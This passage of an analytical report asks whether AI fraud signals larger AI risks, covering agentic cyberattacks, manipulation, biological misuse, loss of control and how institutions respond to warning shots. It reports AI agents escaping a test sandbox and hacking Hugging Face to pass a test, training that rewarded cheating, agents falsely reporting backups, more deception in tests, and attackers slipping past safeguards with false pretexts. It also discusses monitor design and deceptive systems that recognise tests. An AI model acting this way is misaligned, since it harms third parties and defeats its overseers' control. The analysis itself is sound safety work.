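Griffin notes that fraud also accompanied the South Sea Bubble, the railway bubble, the stock market boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom. That makes a link between fraud and financial excess more plausible, but the list includes only booms that ended in famous crashes. To find out how often fraud predicts a crash, researchers would also have to count the booms that had plenty of fraud but ended without one.

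Three cases are too few to estimate how often such warnings prove true. Even if they were a random sample and two of them counted as true warnings, the 95% confidence interval for the share of true warnings would run from about 9% to 99%. The sample also isn't random, because spam was included specifically as an example of a failed warning.

The verdict on each case also depends on which outcome someone picks afterwards. Spam was a false alarm about the end of email. But Cutwail, one of the networks of hijacked computers whose spam Levchenko and colleagues collected in 2010, later sent emails that helped spread the CryptoLocker ransomware. Someone who had treated spam as a warning about hijacked computers rather than crowded inboxes would have been right.

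## Which larger risks share fraud's causes, and which do not?

AI fraud could be an early warning of a larger risk, as spam was of ransomware, if both rely on the same tools or get past the same weak checks. The four larger risks vary widely in how much they have in common with fraud.

| | Who is the adversary? | How often can they try? | Can people see the harm? | Can anyone reverse it? | Who pays for prevention? |
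|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass AI fraud | Criminals who want money | Constantly | Usually, once the money has gone | Sometimes, if a bank refunds the victim | Banks in some countries, platforms in few |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Criminals and states | Often | Ransomware yes, spying often not | Partly, since backups restore files but stolen data stays stolen | Mostly the company under attack, though its customers suffer too |
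| Large-scale manipulation | States, political groups and firms they hire | Often | The content yes, its effect rarely | Unclear, since people can change their minds but an election result stands | Platforms and AI developers |
| Biological misuse | A few people with laboratory skills | Rarely | Yes, but the cause of an outbreak may stay unknown | No | AI developers, laboratories and governments |
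| Loss of control | The AI system itself | Often in testing, perhaps only once when it matters | Perhaps not, if the system hides it | Perhaps not | Mostly AI developers |

### Cyberattacks are the closest match

Like scammers, ransomware gangs want money, can attack many victims and soon learn which methods work. AI agents can now carry out most of an intrusion.

In September 2025, the AI developer Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign and broke into a handful of its targets. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving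 from reconnaissance to attack.

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. If the longest reviews went with the longest jobs, one person could supervise 24 to 30 such jobs at a time. The hackers also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

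The first documented ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI agent became public in July 2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent broke into an exposed server, moved on to a company's production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted other data. When one login failed, the agent fixed the problem within 31 seconds. None of its techniques was new, and several of the weaknesses it exploited had been public for years. The agent never saved the decryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying the ransom.

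Some security specialists think the coverage gave the AI too much credit. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), the analyst Aaron Walton points out that a human still directed the model. Walton thinks this person was an amateur, since a competent extortionist would have kept the key.

If Walton is right, the adversary is the same kind of person who runs scams, and the law can deal with him in the same way. But this is only partly reassuring, because the amateur still destroyed a company's data. Professional gangs have a reason to return files, since future victims won't pay if earlier ones got nothing back. Amateurs with AI agents may not think that far ahead, so AI could make ransomware harder to reverse without making it more sophisticated.

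Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several later attacks in which individuals did what would have taken a skilled team a year earlier. One intruder used a single stolen login token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Intruders at an energy company claimed they could remotely change the current of car chargers in customers' homes. If true, that is closer to an attack on infrastructure than to ordinary data theft.

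Such attempts are common. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, or about 16 a week. This is only a rough guide to the number of attackers, because one person can open many accounts and some attackers go undetected.

All this evidence comes from companies that sell AI or security products. Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, and it published the most notable cases rather than typical ones. The cases show what attackers can do with AI, but not how often they succeed.

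### Automation reached hacking before scams

Fraud would be a leading indicator only if scammers adopted new AI abilities before more dangerous people did. In the documented cases, the more dangerous people adopted them first.

None of the scam insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed had seen AI handle the whole trust-building stage, but Claude Code was already doing most of the work of an espionage campaign by September 2025. The clearest case of automated trust-building at scale dates from April 2026. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was running more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. The studio told users that everyone on the apps was human and charged them for messages. In two weeks, more than 4,700 personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio hired real people mainly for live video calls and social media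 follows, to convince users that the profiles were genuine.

Scammers may have automated their chats earlier without anyone noticing, so the seven-month gap is uncertain. But it makes economic sense for hacking to be automated first, because skilled hackers are scarce and expensive, and replacing one with AI saves far more money than replacing a trafficked chat worker. Where labour is cheap, criminals may therefore not use AI even for work it can do, and someone who watched only scams in 2025 would have underestimated the danger from AI agents.

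### Harm that no single message shows

Fraud and more dangerous uses of AI can both get past a safeguard that judges each message separately, because the harm may become clear only from the whole sequence.

None of the filters that Gressel and colleagues tested caught a romance scam, and the dating apps exploited the same weakness. The apps' instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed that users were paying to talk to someone they believed was human. In a few exchanges that Anthropic examined, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

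The hackers who used Claude Code split their attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic reports that they also told Claude they worked for real security firms and were testing a client's defences. This was impersonation, as in a scam, but the target was an AI model.

If a developer learns to catch dating scams by looking across many conversations and accounts, the same methods should help against espionage. If it then catches a larger share of long-running scams, that would be limited evidence of better protection against hackers.

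Scammers and more worrying users also get access to AI through similar middlemen. The dating studio used resellers that supply AI access through many accounts and hide who the customer is. Another customer used such a reseller to have Claude spend about an hour drafting a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. That reseller had more than a dozen unrelated customers, and a developer that shut it down would have cut them all off, whatever they were doing.

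The resellers also provide better evidence than the fraud cases that restrictions on one AI model lead users to switch to others. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The operator regained access within days and used other companies' more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. One developer's ban may therefore do little unless other developers have similar safeguards.

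### Job fraud that helps pay for weapons

Fraud can also contribute directly to a larger risk, whether or not it is an early warning of one. North Korea sends IT workers to get remote jobs under false identities and takes much of their pay. In July 2026 the United States and ten allies warned that these workers use AI tools to pass as people of other nationalities, and that their earnings fund nuclear and missile programmes, according to The Straits Times' *US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers* (2026).

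A developer suspected of being North Korean did real programming for a South Korean company that hired him under a false identity in 2025. Park (2026), in *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*, reports that this is the first such case the South Korean authorities have disclosed. This kind of fraud differs from a consumer scam because the victim is an employer and the worker often does the job. But it depends on the same ability as a deepfake advert: making a false identity convincing to someone who sees it only on a screen.

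The security firm DTEX traced $1.97 million from North Korea's IT worker scheme through a sanctioned North Korean defence company between December 2025 and February 2026, according to SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war effort, report finds* (2026). That covers one company over three months, so the total could be far larger. DTEX also found that the scheme supports other state activities, including arms for Russia's military, so it is hard to say how much any one weapons programme gains.

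A fake employee can do damage beyond the salary he collects, because he has a login and his colleagues trust him. The allies warned of stolen data and cryptocurrency as well as lost wages. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* reports that the scheme has also spread from technology jobs to healthcare, sales and marketing. It may have spread because technology companies have become better at spotting fake applicants, or because AI is helping the workers do jobs they have no training for.

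An employer who checks identities properly reduces this danger even if fraud is useless as an early warning. But the employer gets only part of the benefit, because most of the people a North Korean missile could threaten have no connection to the company.

### Manipulation has no sales figures

Large-scale manipulation uses many of the same tools as fraud, including fake people, deepfakes and bulk text in many languages, and it often uses the same platforms. Anthropic found that one Kenyan operator used the same method to produce political posts and adverts for shops.

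The main difference between fraud and propaganda is that a scammer knows when a scam has worked, because money arrives. A propagandist can count views, but these may come from fake accounts or people who already agreed. Anthropic found a Turkish company selling an election-manipulation platform for use in Malaysia. The platform had about 1,000 fake accounts and a setting for how many artificial views each politician should receive. A customer who saw millions of views on the platform's dashboard would have had little idea whether any voter had changed their mind.

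Most of the propaganda Anthropic found reached few real people. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, but most drew little visible response. The operations that reached the most real people used state media. One Russian campaign, for example, broadcast through a radio station in the Central African Republic. AI had made the articles easy to write, but the propagandists still needed a way to reach people. Scammers can buy that reach from an advertising platform, and propagandists may be able to do the same.

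Even successful manipulation might not show up in surveys. If a campaign changed the vote of one person in 200, the gap between the parties in a two-party race would move by one percentage point, which could decide a close election. A poll of 1,000 people couldn't reliably detect that change, because the margin of error on each party's share is about three points. If scammers instead robbed one adult in 200, a survey the size of Gallup's would include about 26 victims, most of whom would know they had lost money.

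Incident counts don't solve this problem. Atherton lists 25 influence operations among the incidents added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, almost as many as the 27 scams. But 14 of the 25 concern Kosovo, where Atherton had searched the local press for older cases. Incident counts also don't measure how many people the videos persuaded.

Fraud is therefore a fairly good guide to the tools and channels that propagandists will use, but a poor guide to whether they will succeed, because a method that gets someone to send money to a fake broker may not change that person's politics.

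### Biological misuse has fewer attempts and vaguer signs

A biological attacker gets far fewer attempts than a scammer, because each one takes laboratory work. A successful attack does harm that a refund can't repair, and a contagious pathogen can keep spreading after the attacker is arrested.

The warning signs are also much harder to interpret than a fake investment advert. Anthropic published five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support either medicine or weapons, such as research on bird flu and toxins. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Separately, it reviewed 30 days of use linked to institutions in states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

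A developer that wants to prevent biological misuse has to accept many more false alarms than an advertising platform does. In the earlier example of scam adverts, a ban made sense above a 17% chance of fraud. Now suppose that refusing an honest scientist costs $10,000, as a wrongful ban did there, but helping an attacker adds $100 million to the expected damage. Refusal makes sense when the chance that the user is an attacker exceeds

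10,000 / (10,000 + 100,000,000) ≈ 0.01%,

or about one in 10,000. Of every 10,000 people refused at exactly this threshold, about 9,999 would be honest. That is a large cost to science, and it explains why developers want to know who their users are instead of relying only on filters. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

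Judging by fraud may also lead people to underestimate biological safeguards. Unlike the chat in a romance scam, a request to make a virus more transmissible contains technical details that a filter can detect. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's filters restricted the researcher to its weakest models, and the company thinks these gave only limited help. The filters let most of the toxin research through because Anthropic designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from studying new compounds.

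Fraud can still provide evidence about shared access controls. If a scam network can easily return after a ban, someone with more dangerous plans may be able to as well. But fraud data do not help assess the rest of a biological attack, which happens in a laboratory.

### When the adversary is the AI system

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Arresting every scammer would end AI fraud but do nothing about misalignment, which can happen even if everyone involved means well.

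An AI system outside human control might hide what it is doing, as scammers do. Fraud victims usually find out eventually because their money is missing, but a system that conceals its goals may leave no such evidence, particularly if people rely on it to report on its own work.

The espionage campaign is a small example of this problem. The hackers had delegated most of the work to Claude and couldn't trust everything it told them. The ransomware agent also wrote that it had backed up the victim's data elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence that it had. These were probably ordinary errors. Grey and Segerie define deception as a mismatch between what a model represents internally and what it outputs, so proving it would require looking inside the model as well as showing that its claims are false.

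We can therefore learn very little from fraud about whether developers can build AI systems that stay under control, but we could learn something about how companies treat known dangers. Grey and Segerie list several conditions that make every kind of AI risk worse, including competition that rushes companies into releasing products, poor coordination, and corporate indifference to known risks when profits are at stake. Meta's internal documents provide a good example of this indifference.

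But a company that tolerates fraud won't necessarily tolerate other dangers. Meta earned money from scam adverts, while an AI developer would earn nothing from a system that escaped its control, and the developer could be among the first victims. It might still take too much risk, because careful testing takes time and a competitor may release its model first. Meta's income from scammers is poor evidence about risks caused by that kind of competition.

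### Could smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that a catastrophe may accumulate from smaller harms. On this view, fraud could be part of the catastrophe rather than a sign of a separate one.

Grey and Segerie describe several ways AI might gradually weaken a society without any single system misbehaving. For example, AI-made content could make it hard to tell what is true, or people could come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. Fraud fits the first example best, because someone who has seen enough deepfakes may stop believing genuine warnings from a bank or a government.

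Whether such harms build up depends on how fast society recovers. Suppose AI does *h* units of lasting damage each year, and people repair a fraction *r* of the existing damage. If *D* is the damage at the end of a year, then

D next year = (1 − r) × D this year + h.

The total damage eventually levels off at h / r, where h is the new damage each year and r is the share of old damage repaired each year. With ten units of new damage a year and half of the old damage repaired, the total never rises above 20. If people repair only a tenth, it approaches 100 and passes 60 in the ninth year. The new damage each year is the same in both cases, so someone who counted only that would see no difference.

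Recovery might also slow as the damage grows. If people stop trusting their bank's warnings, the bank will find it harder to stop the next scam, and the damage might not level off.

The argument is plausible for the erosion of trust, but it needs a clear link between the smaller harms and the final disaster. North Korean job fraud has such a link because the money goes to a weapons programme. Fake shopping adverts have no obvious link to a pandemic, however much they cost. Fraud losses also measure yearly harm but not the rate of recovery, which matters just as much in this model.

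The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In the example above, raising the repair rate from 10% to 20% would halve the long-run damage, as would halving the yearly harm.

Experience with fraud and cybercrime supports this approach. Email stayed usable because filters blocked most spam, and many UK banks improved their controls once they had to refund victims. A backup protects a company from ransomware whether a person or an AI agent encrypted its files. None of these defences depends on predicting which AI tool criminals will use next.

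Resilience works less well when the harm is fast and permanent. Hospitals, vaccines and disease monitoring can limit a pandemic, but they can't bring back the people who die before the response starts. Resilience against loss of control is even more uncertain, because the AI system might interfere with the recovery, which isn't a problem when a bank restores a stolen balance.

### Is superintelligence a different kind of danger?

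In February 2026, Atherton described the dominant threat pattern as "industrialized plausibility", his term for realistic content that is cheap to produce and poorly checked. He wrote that people should not think of the pattern as "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than humans.

This is a good description of the harms in his database. It fits scams, much propaganda and the North Korean job fraud, but hacking less well, because malicious software has to work, not just look convincing. But we can't learn much from past incidents about a disaster that hasn't happened. Suppose superintelligent AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through three months without one would be 99.75%, compared with 100% if there were no danger. We therefore can't settle the question with Atherton's 108 new incidents from three months.

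Grey and Segerie explain why some researchers consider the gravest AI risks different in kind. People usually improve safety by learning from accidents, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to learn. An AI system might also behave well during training, then pursue other goals once it is powerful enough, which Grey and Segerie call a "treacherous turn".

If a system can recognise tests, good results are weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is hiding harmful goals, and that a safe system passes a given test 99% of the time. If a deceptive system also passes 99% of the time, a pass leaves the estimate at 10%. If a deceptive system passes only half the time, one pass lowers the estimate to about 5%, and ten independent passes to about one in 8,000.

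The risk from a deceptive AI system depends almost entirely on whether it can recognise when it is being tested. Success or failure in stopping scammers provides no evidence about that, so someone who thinks superintelligence is a different kind of danger can accept every figure about fraud without changing their mind.

A risk that ends up different in kind from fraud could still give warnings as it develops. Grey and Segerie note that severe risks could emerge suddenly or after a longer period of increasing danger, depending on how AI develops. If abilities grow gradually, some systems will probably try to deceive people before they are good at it, and developers will catch them. Conspicuous failures do happen. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test and were found out. If abilities instead jump within a few weeks, the first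 system that tries to escape control might already be able to hide the attempt.

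## Do companies and governments respond faster when the danger is greater?

A conspicuous AI failure only helps if people draw the right conclusion from it and act in time. Researchers and campaigners have argued for years about whether people would. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a real case they can examine, and they can use it to test the claim about how institutions respond on something more dangerous than a fake advert.

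### Three views of warning shots

Some people expect a visible incident to make strict rules possible, because legislators find it much easier to defend a costly rule once the harm it addresses has happened. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied disasters such as hurricanes and oil spills. He found that a disaster can push its subject up the political agenda, but that the effect depends heavily on which groups are organised to make use of it.

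OpenAI now makes a version of this argument. Seven weeks after the company admitted its part in the break-in, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules.

Others expect people to explain an incident away or blame the wrong thing. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that early failures look harmless because weak systems cause them. When a slightly stronger system fails in the same way, people are already used to it. It also argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster people survive will probably come from a weaker system. AI companies could then argue that the solution is a smarter AI.

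If Anyone Builds It gives two precedents for how governments respond to disasters. Covid killed millions of people, and experts still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory, yet governments did not ban the riskiest virus research. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks but which some American officials had already wanted to overthrow. The second example shows that a shock can produce an enormous response, but that the response may follow a plan someone had already made. People who hope for strict AI rules after a disaster therefore have a reason to draft them beforehand.

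A third group values incidents mainly as failures to study, much as aviation investigators study crashes, and considers finding the cause more important than frightening the public. According to The Decoder, METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, wants independent investigators to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

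*If Anyone Builds It* doubts that developers can do this. NASA's engineers could trace the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew to probable causes because they understood every part of the spacecraft. The book argues that AI developers just retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare.

OpenAI's own investigation got further than that. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on tasks that may have been impossible had kept trying riskier methods. The company also found that an earlier training run had rewarded related kinds of cheating. These findings are specific enough to act on, and OpenAI says it now rewards models for stopping when a task is broken. But it says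 only that the earlier rewards "may have contributed", a much less definite explanation than NASA could give for a fire.

### When is it worth waiting for a warning?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and acting too late. A warning shot would resolve this dilemma, but only if it came in time. A simple model shows how much the timing matters.

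Suppose a rule costs *C*, and that there is a probability *p* that a danger is real and would cause a loss *L* without the rule. If the danger is real, a clear warning comes in time with probability *w*. A government that acts now pays C. A government that waits can expect to lose

p × (w × C + (1 − w) × L),

because it pays for the rule if a warning comes and suffers the whole loss if none does.

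If p is 10% and the loss is 100 times the cost of the rule, waiting is cheaper only when the chance of a timely warning is above 91%. If the loss is only 15 times the cost, a 36% chance is enough. Waiting is therefore often sensible for ordinary harms but seldom for catastrophic ones.

This assumes that the early rule works. If it would prevent only half of the larger loss, while a rule written after a warning would prevent all of it, waiting is better once the chance of a warning is above 40%. Much of the disagreement about warning shots is about how likely a timely warning is and how badly legislators would write a rule without one.

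Governments have an option between a strict rule and no rule, which is to require companies to report dangerous incidents. This costs little and makes it more likely that a warning reaches someone who can act on it.

### Near misses can make people bolder

Even a timely warning can backfire. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge a fictional manager who had cut corners on a spacecraft. In one version, the craft developed a fault and survived only by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly as when nothing had gone wrong, although the manager had been just as careless as in the version where the craft was lost.

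In another experiment, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover through bad weather or stop. Those who heard that the rover had come through similar weather were more likely to keep driving, even though everyone had the same figures for the chance of damage.

Escaping a disaster can justify some added confidence, but usually not much. If an operation is equally likely to have a 1% or a 20% chance of disaster each time, one safe outcome lowers the probability that it is the more dangerous kind from 50% to about 45%. Ten safe outcomes in a row lower it to about 11%. If an investigator can see that an escape was pure luck, it should not reassure anyone.

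*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, found that people become bolder when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but take more precautions when they see it as a disaster that nearly happened. The same facts can support either description, so a company's account of its own incident may influence how careful its staff are afterwards.

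### Can steady losses raise an alarm?

Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. Fraud causes harm but lacks the other features. The losses reported to the FBI in 2025 average about $57 million a day. The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare cost the company's owner about as much as 54 days of those losses, but officials and the public learned of it at the same time.

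Steady harm can still lead to strict laws when people campaign against it. Drunk driving killed Americans one crash at a time for decades. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, founded in 1980, helped persuade Congress to pass a 1984 law pressing every state to raise its drinking age to 21.

Journalists can also draw attention to an ongoing harm the way a sudden event would. The U.S. Virgin Islands sued Meta a month after Reuters published its first stories about the company's internal documents, though many attorneys general had complained to Meta before that.

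In both cases people demanded action on the harm they were already facing. Fraud victims and their supporters ask for refunds and better checks on adverts, neither of which would have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment. Even real alarm about fraud may therefore do nothing about larger risks, which is a problem for the alarm claim.

What is publicly known about OpenAI's change of course supports the same conclusion. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, attributes the new caution to former researchers' warnings, resignations and disclosures about agents breaking out of test environments, and does not list scams among the causes.

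### The break-in and the responses to it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack another company, and they seem to have done it mainly to pass the test.

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The table counts weeks from OpenAI's disclosure.

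| Date in 2026 | Weeks | Response | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | 4 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned run | No |
| 24 August | 5 | Alabama announces a subpoena to OpenAI | Only to provide information |
| By 2 September | 6 | Anthropic pauses some training | No |
| 20 September | 9 | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October | No |
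| 28 September | 10 | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | No |
| October | 12–14 | The FTC confirms subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, then demands testimony from Anthropic executives | Only to provide information |
| 16 November | 17 | California sues OpenAI | No ruling yet |
| 18 November | 17 | OpenAI publishes new safety rules | No |
| 4 December | 19 | The European Commission reportedly plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month | Not yet |
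| 4 December | 19 | Congress has three major proposals on advanced AI | None is law |

Companies responded before governments did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August measures to both the break-in and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Because of those signs, OpenAI might have paused some work even if its agents had never reached Hugging Face.

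*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the September pause followed new incidents in which agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, got into government websites without permission. An earlier pause, in August, had therefore not solved the problem.

OpenAI's November rules, set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*, cover models from research to public release. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These changes are substantial, but OpenAI set the rules itself and can change them.

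### A fast lawsuit and no new federal law

California sued OpenAI 17 weeks after the company's disclosure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. Over scam adverts, an attorney general first sued Meta about 20 months after the European Commission opened its case, which has now gone 31 months without a binding decision.

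Greater danger may explain some of the difference. Hugging Face lost far less than fraud victims lose in a year, so officials were probably reacting to what the agents might do next rather than to the damage. But the Hugging Face case was also much easier to bring. OpenAI had admitted that its agents were responsible, and the company and its records are in California. In the Morocoin case, the SEC had to work out who was behind several false identities, and money was going to Asia.

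The FTC's action is harder to interpret. Its inquiry began in the summer and concerns possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the subpoenas asked for documents about privacy policies as well as safety incidents. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies also received demands for testimony. Congress has given the FTC no rule for AI agents that escape, so the agency is using powers it already had for other purposes.

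The US government was able to issue mandatory rules only three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown because a federal agency already had authority over pipeline security. The UK's refund rule for banks also came from an existing payments regulator. For advanced AI, the proposals in Congress would first have to create a regulator, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). So the lack of a binding rule after 19 weeks may reflect the absence of a regulator more than how seriously politicians take the danger.

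Some proposals also fit the break-in better than others. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders without being told to. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, two years after the break-in.

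The existing laws have similar gaps. California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because nobody was hurt and the law excludes this kind of safety testing, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose AI until 2 August, a few weeks after the break-in. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research and so doesn't cover a company's internal tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

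If those lawyers are right, the Commission will have to find another basis for a case or wait for the law to change. Even if they are wrong, the steps after opening an investigation can take a long time, as the Meta case shows.

Some officials have also described the incident in ways that could lead to the wrong rule. Alabama's announcement calls it a "massive artificial intelligence data breach" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which the Pennsylvania Attorney General issued for a coalition of 15 states, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model. Iowa's announcement describes OpenAI as "unleashing" the model, but also blames a badly managed security test (Iowa Attorney General).

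People familiar with data breaches and faulty products will naturally describe an AI incident in those terms. But a rule about product releases wouldn't cover a model that escapes during testing, and a rule about customer data wouldn't cover agents that break into a company without taking customer data. Officials noticed the incident and acted on it, but partly as if it were a more familiar problem, which is a mild example of what pessimists about warning shots predict.

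### OpenAI before and after it went public

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the system and the tests resumed, and within days agents were inside Hugging Face.

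This looks like the near-miss effect that Dillon and Tinsley found. The decision of 27 June may be an example of it, but the July decision probably isn't. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, and people can't grow bolder from a near miss they haven't heard of. The problem was closer to the one at Texas City, where BP kept its records of earlier releases from the same stack in different places and nobody put them together.

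It also differs from what happened at Meta, where managers knew roughly how much the scam adverts earned. Nothing in OpenAI's own account suggests that anyone profited from letting the agents continue, though the California case may test that account.

Incentives could still have played a part. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. As with voice cloning, the company keeps the savings from skipping the safeguard, while others bear part of the harm.

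Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. It has also accepted delays to its research. OpenAI would have little reason to do either if it cared only about this quarter's revenue.

### Why hold back a model?

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because the company gave up sales. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence was one of the traits OpenAI blamed for the break-in, so the company seems to have applied what it learned. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the tests also found more deception.

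Someone who expected AI developers to behave as Meta did with scam adverts would not have predicted this. But OpenAI lost only some weeks of sales, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

It also had unusual reasons to look careful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of about a trillion dollars, and that they seemed to be competing over which was more attuned to safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic insisted its own measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. About two weeks later, Anthropic paused some training after a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. By then the institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Axios, *OpenAI's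 Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

An invented example shows how a share sale could change the decision. Suppose that delaying a model costs $300 million in sales and cuts the chance of a public incident from 10% to 2%. If an incident just before the share sale would cost the company $5 billion, the delay saves $400 million on average and is worth it. If an incident a year later would cost only $2 billion, the same delay saves $160 million, and a company interested only in profit would release the model even though it is just as dangerous.

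OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September to keep enough capacity for existing subscribers. Pausing a training run can free up chips for customers, so OpenAI may have given up less by pausing than it would have in a month with lower demand.

People who left the companies were more critical. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called its culture "broken" when he quit, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. People who resign over safety are not a representative sample of the staff, but Robinson was well placed to know what the reports left out.

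The companies' promises before the break-in give some support to the critics. KQED cites a report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The report found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models came close to certain limits. Within weeks, two of the four had paused some work anyway, so the companies' written promises seem to have been a poor guide to whether they would pause.

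### How much can one incident show?

After the break-in, OpenAI paused training and held back a model. This shows that companies do not always ignore a danger until a law makes them act.

It can't establish how companies and governments usually respond. In the earlier example with invented numbers, slow enforcement against fraud raised the estimated chance of slow oversight from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that a lawsuit within four months has a 60% chance if oversight of the harder risks is going to be fast, and a 40% chance if it is going to be slow, since suing a company that has admitted responsibility is fairly easy. The lawsuit brings the estimate back to

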